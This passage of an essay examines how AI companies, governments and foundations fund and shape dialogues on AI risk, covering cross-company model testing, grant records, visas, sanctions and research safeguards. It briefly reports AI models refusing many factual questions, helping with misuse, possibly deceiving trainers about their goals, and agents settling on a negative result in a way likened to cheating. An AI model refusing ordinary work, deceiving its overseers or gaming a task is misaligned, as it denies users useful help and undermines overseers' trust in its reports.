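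Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. An employee takes little risk by signing a general warning that her chief executive has also signed, as more than a thousand employees did with "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Supporting a former colleague who attacks one's own employer shows more. But Hubinger is senior and hard to replace, so his freedom to speak is weak evidence that a junior engineer on a work visa has the same freedom.

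Companies have also let competitors examine their models. In summer 2025 Anthropic ran its safety tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models in most of the simulated situations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither result clearly favours one company. Refusing to answer avoids errors but makes a model less useful, and the two companies had made different choices about that trade-off.

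Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is good evidence that commercial rivalry doesn't always determine what a company publishes. The exchange also gave each company a check by people with the skill and computing power to do it properly, and few universities could have provided that. But both companies chose their own tests, and neither is neutral about how strict safety standards should be. The exchange probably missed any problems that both companies tend to overlook.

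Such an exchange also depends on goodwill between competitors. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. An independent tester with a legal right of access would not risk losing it in a commercial dispute.

### Do warnings of catastrophe help the companies?

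Some critics make the opposite accusation, that companies encourage fear of catastrophe because it helps them. Frightening descriptions make a product sound powerful and may attract investors. They can also lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which would fit Andrew Ng's complaint about open-source AI. In Nature's 2023 editorial, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, said that letters from industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

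Companies may have helped to spread concern about AI risk, but commercial interest can't explain why it exists. If warnings were mainly a commercial strategy, they would come mostly from people who profit from them, but many respondents to the AI Impacts survey share the concern and few of them work at the leading companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began to warn publicly, and MIRI was warning of superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

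The companies' behaviour towards regulation is also mixed evidence. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that hoped fear would lead to rules against smaller competitors should have welcomed a bill that applied only to the largest models. The opposition better fits a different version of the charge, in which executives like talking about distant catastrophes but resist costly requirements to prevent them.

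Strauss and colleagues think that concern about existential risk led companies to treat the model as the source of danger, and so to neglect research on how people use the finished product. Their data are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that companies study models because they build them.

Executives' motives also have little bearing on whether they are right. Amodei may want slower development because he fears disaster, because it would benefit Anthropic, or both. Participants in a dialogue can give his opinion less weight because of his possible commercial interest, but that is no reason to discount an experiment they can repeat themselves.

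## Government and philanthropic sponsors

Researchers who don't want to depend on AI companies mostly turn to governments and foundations. These sponsors have their own opinions about AI risk, and governments can also do things no company can, such as refuse a visa or classify a result. The table shows who paid for six of the main dialogues and who controlled them. Several entries are unclear, mostly about funding and how the organisers chose guests.

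| Dialogue | Convener | Known funders | Who chose the participants | Who controlled the text | Funding disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum, with four senior scientists | Open Philanthropy, Packard Foundation | Organisers; criteria unclear | The participants, who sign it | In the funders' grant records; full budget unclear |
| Forecasting collaboration, 2023 | Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) | Open Philanthropy | FRI, partly on the advice of the funder's staff | FRI's researchers | Yes |
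| Workshop on automated AI research, 2025 | CSET | Unclear; Open Philanthropy is CSET's largest donor | Unclear | The organisers and some participants | For CSET as a whole |
| CRUX study of AI-run research, 2026 | A core team based mainly at Princeton | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences; credits from OpenAI | Unclear | The core team, with comments from collaborators | Yes |
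| International AI Safety Report | British government, after the Bletchley summit | British government provides the secretariat; other payments unclear | Governments nominated the advisory panel; choice of writers unclear | The writers and the chair | Sponsor named; costs unclear |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | Unclear | Organisers, by invitation | Lead writers, with a steering committee | Unclear |

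There is no sign that a sponsor had the final say over any of the six texts. Bengio and colleagues, for example, state that the experts had full discretion over the content of the International AI Safety Report. Sponsors had more opportunity to influence who took part, and the public record has the least detail on this.

### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants, totalling $1,167,513, to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy provided 72% of these known grants, but its share of the dialogues' total cost could be quite different because its money was for the forum's policy work in general. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum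 operated under FAR.AI's legal umbrella until late 2024, so earlier donations may appear under that name. Local partners such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory may also have paid some of the costs.

The Safe AI Forum says that it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. This statement rules out one conflict of interest but does not identify the Forum's funders.

CSET's *Funding Policy* lists donors by size, with Open Philanthropy alone in the top band of "$10,000,000+". Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a founding grant of $55 million in January 2019, and Open Philanthropy later gave CSET another $42 million. The other donors, which include Google's charitable arm, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation, together gave between $8 million and $66 million, judging by the limits of their bands. If the list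 covers CSET's whole history, Open Philanthropy provided between 60% and 92% of the money.

CSET says it chooses its subjects from policymakers' questions and its staff's own ideas. Employees have to declare outside interests in a register, and a manager may take them off a project. These rules are sensible, but the register is internal and does not cover donors' wishes.

Who writes a workshop's report can matter as much as who funds the workshop. Toner and colleagues thank Sayash Kapoor for contributing to the CSET workshop but note that he was unable to help write the report. Thomas Larsen, from the opposite camp, was a co-author. The report describes both camps' views, and Kapoor soon agreed with Larsen in print that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Still, the report's first conclusion is that extreme scenarios deserve preparation now, and readers can't tell how Kapoor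 would have worded it.

### How governments influence a discussion

Governments influence research most simply by paying for it. When officials announce which subjects they will support, other subjects shrink without being banned. In July 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services offered £15 million for research on alignment. A student who has yet to choose a subject will probably take such an offer into account, while an established professor who studies hiring discrimination can ignore it.

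Governments also choose the words used in contracts, calls for proposals and the names of institutions. A vague word can help people with different concerns agree on a text. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official can support a text on AI *anquan* while thinking of social stability, and a Western scientist can sign the English version while thinking of loss of control. A government that insists on "security" makes some of these agreements harder to reach, though it may also expose a disagreement that the vaguer word had hidden.

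The sponsor's or host's mission can affect which policies participants discuss. CSET's mission is to study security and technology, and Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on automated research in foreign companies. They also say that controls on computing power could slow competitors. These are reasonable options for an American security institute to raise, but a Chinese scientist could hardly endorse them publicly.

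Classification prevents some participants in a discussion from seeing the evidence that others rely on. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. Much of what would make an answer dangerous is itself secret, so a tester who is alarmed by a result can't explain why to a sceptic who lacks clearance, and the sceptic has to trust her or disregard the result. Under a 1985 presidential directive, basic research should stay open as far as possible, and the government should use classification if it needs to restrict it. This protects university papers but doesn't give outsiders access to tests that were secret from the start.

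### Priorities and restrictions on speech

A government that stops funding a subject is changing its priorities, but if it also penalises scientists for what they say about that subject in their own time or in work funded by others, it is restricting speech. American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In 2013 the Supreme Court accepted that the government may choose which programmes to fund, but ruled that it could not require groups fighting HIV to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding, because that condition governed what they said outside the programme.

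By this test, the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes was a change of priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as the end of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The renamed centre kept the task of testing models for cyber and biological risks.

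The British institute's staff have continued to publish critical work under their own names. The CRUX study by Kirgis and colleagues has 24 authors, six of whom work at the institute, including the reviewer who called an agent's experiments "bizarre". But the study is about capabilities, which remain a priority for the institute, so it is weak evidence of how free staff would be to publish on a subject the institute has dropped.

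More than 200 companies, universities and other groups had joined a consortium to work with the American institute. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new version of their cooperation agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The new version made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. It dropped earlier encouragement to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, as well as work on labelling AI-generated content.

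The new agreement did not forbid members to speak, since they could still study fairness elsewhere. But the term "ideological bias" is too vague to guide a scientist. If a model rejects more loan applications from women than from equally qualified men, a researcher might correct this to remove bias, and an official who dislikes such corrections might see the change as adding it. A researcher who could lose a partnership over an unclear rule is safest working on something else, and this caution leaves no evidence because the study never happens.

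In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that staff at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) were checking grants against a list of words associated with diversity. The list included "biases", which machine-learning researchers also use for purely statistical errors. From April the agency cancelled more than a thousand grants, and it announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. This restriction matters for the dispute about AI because most respondents to the AI Impacts survey considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern.

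Cancelling existing grants because of the opinions they seem to express is closer to a penalty than refusing to fund new work on misinformation, which is a change of priorities, even if a bad one. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. She found that the cancellations that targeted diversity work had probably discriminated against a viewpoint. The ruling was preliminary, and the government appealed.

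The US government proposed cutting the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half while largely protecting AI research, but Congress rejected most of the cut. If the full cut had gone through, technical AI research would have kept its funding while many of the social scientists who study AI's effects lost theirs. The imbalance between the two groups would have grown even without any rule about what either could say.

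### Visas and sanctions

Governments' visa decisions affect which scientists can attend a meeting. In 2018 Canada refused or delayed visas for many African researchers who wanted to attend a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in Montreal. For its 2025 meeting in San Diego, NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City, partly because of visa problems. A second site lets more people present papers, but researchers at different sites still can't meet in person.

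Sanctions can exclude researchers even when no travel is required. In March 2026, according to Wired, NeurIPS announced in its handbook that it could not provide services such as peer review to institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a search tool covering several government lists, which include large Chinese technology companies such as Huawei. Chinese researchers threatened a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count papers from the 2026 conference when evaluating researchers.

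NeurIPS quickly reversed the rule and limited the exclusion to a narrower list. It said a misunderstanding with its lawyers had led it to cite far more restrictions than the government required it to follow. In 2019, the engineering association IEEE similarly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules.

Organisers are likely to make such mistakes because they can face heavy penalties for being too lax, but usually only complaints for being too strict. A government could prevent many of these mistakes by stating publicly and plainly that peer review and attendance are legal. The dispute also weakens Rishi Bommasani's proposal that NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI. An American foundation runs the conference and must obey American sanctions, so Chinese scientists have reason to doubt that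 the conference can represent them.

Fear of investigation can have the same effect as a formal ban. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted academics under its China Initiative over undisclosed links to China, and several of the cases collapsed. Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States are the people best placed to interpret between the two countries' research communities, but in a survey of about 1,300 of them, conducted around the end of that period, 65% were worried about collaborating with China.

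### Constraints on scientists in China

Chinese scientists face tighter limits, which outsiders find harder to document. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they did and whom they met.

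A scientist whose government questions her when she returns from a confidential meeting may not be able to keep to the Chatham House Rule, so other participants should assume that officials may learn what they said. That can be useful if they want to send Beijing a message, but it discourages them from admitting doubts about their own government's policy.

A revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The term is broad enough that an employee of a state laboratory may not know whether she is allowed to describe a failed safety test.

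Chinese participants also have difficulty discussing harms caused by their own state. None of the five red lines from the Beijing meeting concerns surveillance or censorship. The meeting was about extreme risks, which may fully explain the omission. But a dialogue between AI ethics researchers from both countries would have to discuss surveillance, and probably could not do so freely in Beijing.

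American scientists who lose a grant because of their research subject can complain to a newspaper and sometimes win in court. Chinese scientists have far less protection, so their silence is weaker evidence of agreement. The US government also exerts pressure, however. It removed "AI safety" from the agreement with its own partners, while China's government has allowed its scientists to sign texts on loss of control since 2023.

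### Did a few donors build the field?

Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is "by far" the biggest funder of AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It usually finds projects through its own research, which gives an advantage to people its staff already know.

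Open Philanthropy has given money to all four of the non-governmental organisers in the table. It was most closely involved in the 2023 forecasting collaboration. It paid for the project, its staff suggested people for the concerned group, and Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, was among those who commented on the draft report. The same organisation therefore had a role in funding, recruitment and feedback, although none of this was secret and asking worried people to recommend other worried people is a reasonable way to fill one side of a debate. Open Philanthropy also gave FRI $358,850 for a separate project to forecast warning signs in advanced AI.

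Critics argue that such funders created the field's shared assumptions as well as its jobs. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get advice from one grantee, win a prize from another and then join a third. At each stage, people who already think catastrophe is plausible judge her work, which can make the community's opinions more uniform even if nobody lies or excludes critics.

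In Scientific American, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says more people are reconsidering whether effective altruism, the movement from which Open Philanthropy grew, should "set the agenda" for AI regulation.

There is good evidence that the money was concentrated and that the same people had ties to both philanthropy and AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz invested in its first large funding round. Because of these ties, philanthropy is not simply an independent alternative to company money.

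The evidence that funding changed anyone's conclusions is much weaker. Nobody has compared AI safety researchers funded by this donor with similar researchers who aren't, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. The donor may mostly have supported people who were already worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had long, successful careers in mainstream AI before they warned of catastrophe, so foundation funding is unlikely to explain their views.

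Critics can more fairly say that sponsors influence which risks get attention. When a donor pays for forecasts of extinction, that risk becomes easier to discuss in numbers, while researchers who study other harms have no comparable figure. A minister may then treat extinction as the more serious risk.

### Paying for doubt

Open Philanthropy also paid for work that tested its own assumptions. In 2023 it ran an essay competition on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It awarded $225,000 to six essays, most of which argued against reasons for alarm. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI arriving soon. Another winning essay estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI system would by default deceive its trainers about its goals.

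Some of the funded research also produced results that would disappoint a donor who only wanted to spread concern. The 2023 collaboration hardly changed the sceptics' views. Coefficient Giving then helped to pay for the CRUX study, several of whose leaders publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The study's agents failed to produce an acceptable research paper. *SAgE*, the page of a Princeton University research group that includes several members of the CRUX core team, also lists Coefficient Giving as a funder.

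OpenAI gave CRUX free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but this doesn't seem to have led to favourable treatment either. Kirgis and colleagues reported that the model's paper contributed nothing new, and that OpenAI had advertised the model's help in training another model but had not mentioned it in its 81-page safety document.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whose survey received money from Open Philanthropy, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. Toner and colleagues cite that essay in their workshop report.

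These examples are good evidence against the charge that the donor pays only for conclusions it likes, but weaker evidence against the complaint about its agenda. The essay competition, the forecasting study and CRUX are all about how soon powerful AI will come or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A sceptic can win a prize by arguing that it will not come soon or is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but these projects don't address the concerns of a researcher who thinks discrimination matters more.

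AI ethics researchers can apply to other foundations. In October 2025 ten of these, including MacArthur, Ford and Packard, announced a joint plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people and communities. This gives AI ethics a problem similar to that of AI safety, because a few large donors with shared values may come to influence what its researchers assume. The Packard Foundation is unusual in funding both fields. It made its first grant to the International Dialogues under "special initiatives" and its second under "democracy, rights, and governance", so it apparently sees the two subjects as connected.

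### Which safeguards work

Most of the research on sponsor influence comes from medicine and psychology. It supports some safeguards much better than others.

The strongest evidence is for fixing the method and the right to publish before anyone knows the result. Since 2000, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute has required researchers to register their trials in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large trials published before the change reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan. Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of such studies confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. The groups also differed in other ways, but these gaps are very large.

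A dialogue could copy this through a contract that lets the organisers publish whatever happens and gives the sponsor no right to delay the text. The organisers would also publish their questions and each side's predictions before the first meeting. FRI partly does this by giving its forecasting questions fixed dates and conditions. CRUX surveyed its collaborators' predictions before the tests but has not published separate predictions for each camp.

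Recording dissent also has some support. In laboratory experiments, groups whose members start with different preferences tend to share more information and choose better than groups that start in agreement. Those experiments studied dissent during discussion, so they don't show that publishing it helps readers. But publishing it takes little effort, and CRUX is a good example. Kirgis and colleagues blame the agents' failure on a lack of creativity, but they report that some co-authors blame faulty reasoning instead, or think the agents committed to an idea too early. Some collaborators also thought that settling so quickly for a negative result resembled cheating on the task. Readers who distrust the core team can therefore see where its colleagues disagreed with it. However, the core team decided which disagreements to report, and a note written by the dissenters themselves would be better.

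Nobody seems to have tested whether independent selection of participants improves dialogue on AI risk, but the case for it is strong because the choice of participants can decide the result in advance. Independent selection would also be easy. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 1% or less. An organiser who invited 22 of them at random could expect about 11 from the first group and five or six from the second, without asking a donor for names. The survey has biases and some invitees would refuse, but the organiser could publish the refusals.

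Judging by one encouraging case, mixed funding works best when the sponsors want different things. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and car manufacturers have each provided about half the core funding of the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution. In the 1990s industry disputed two major studies linking fine particles to early death. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the results. Both sides could accept this because neither had paid for the reanalysis alone.

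CRUX also appears to have a mix of sponsors, since two foundations fund it. But their donors, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences and Dustin Moskovitz, both invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 round, and CRUX's main tests used Anthropic's models. There is no sign that this affected the results, which were unflattering. A better mix of sponsors for a dialogue on AI risk would include a foundation concerned mainly with present harms, or a government that doubts the danger.

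Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but it doesn't work well on its own. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. Readers still need to know who paid, since they can't check anything else without that. But if a report only thanks a foundation, readers can't tell whether the foundation also suggested the guests.
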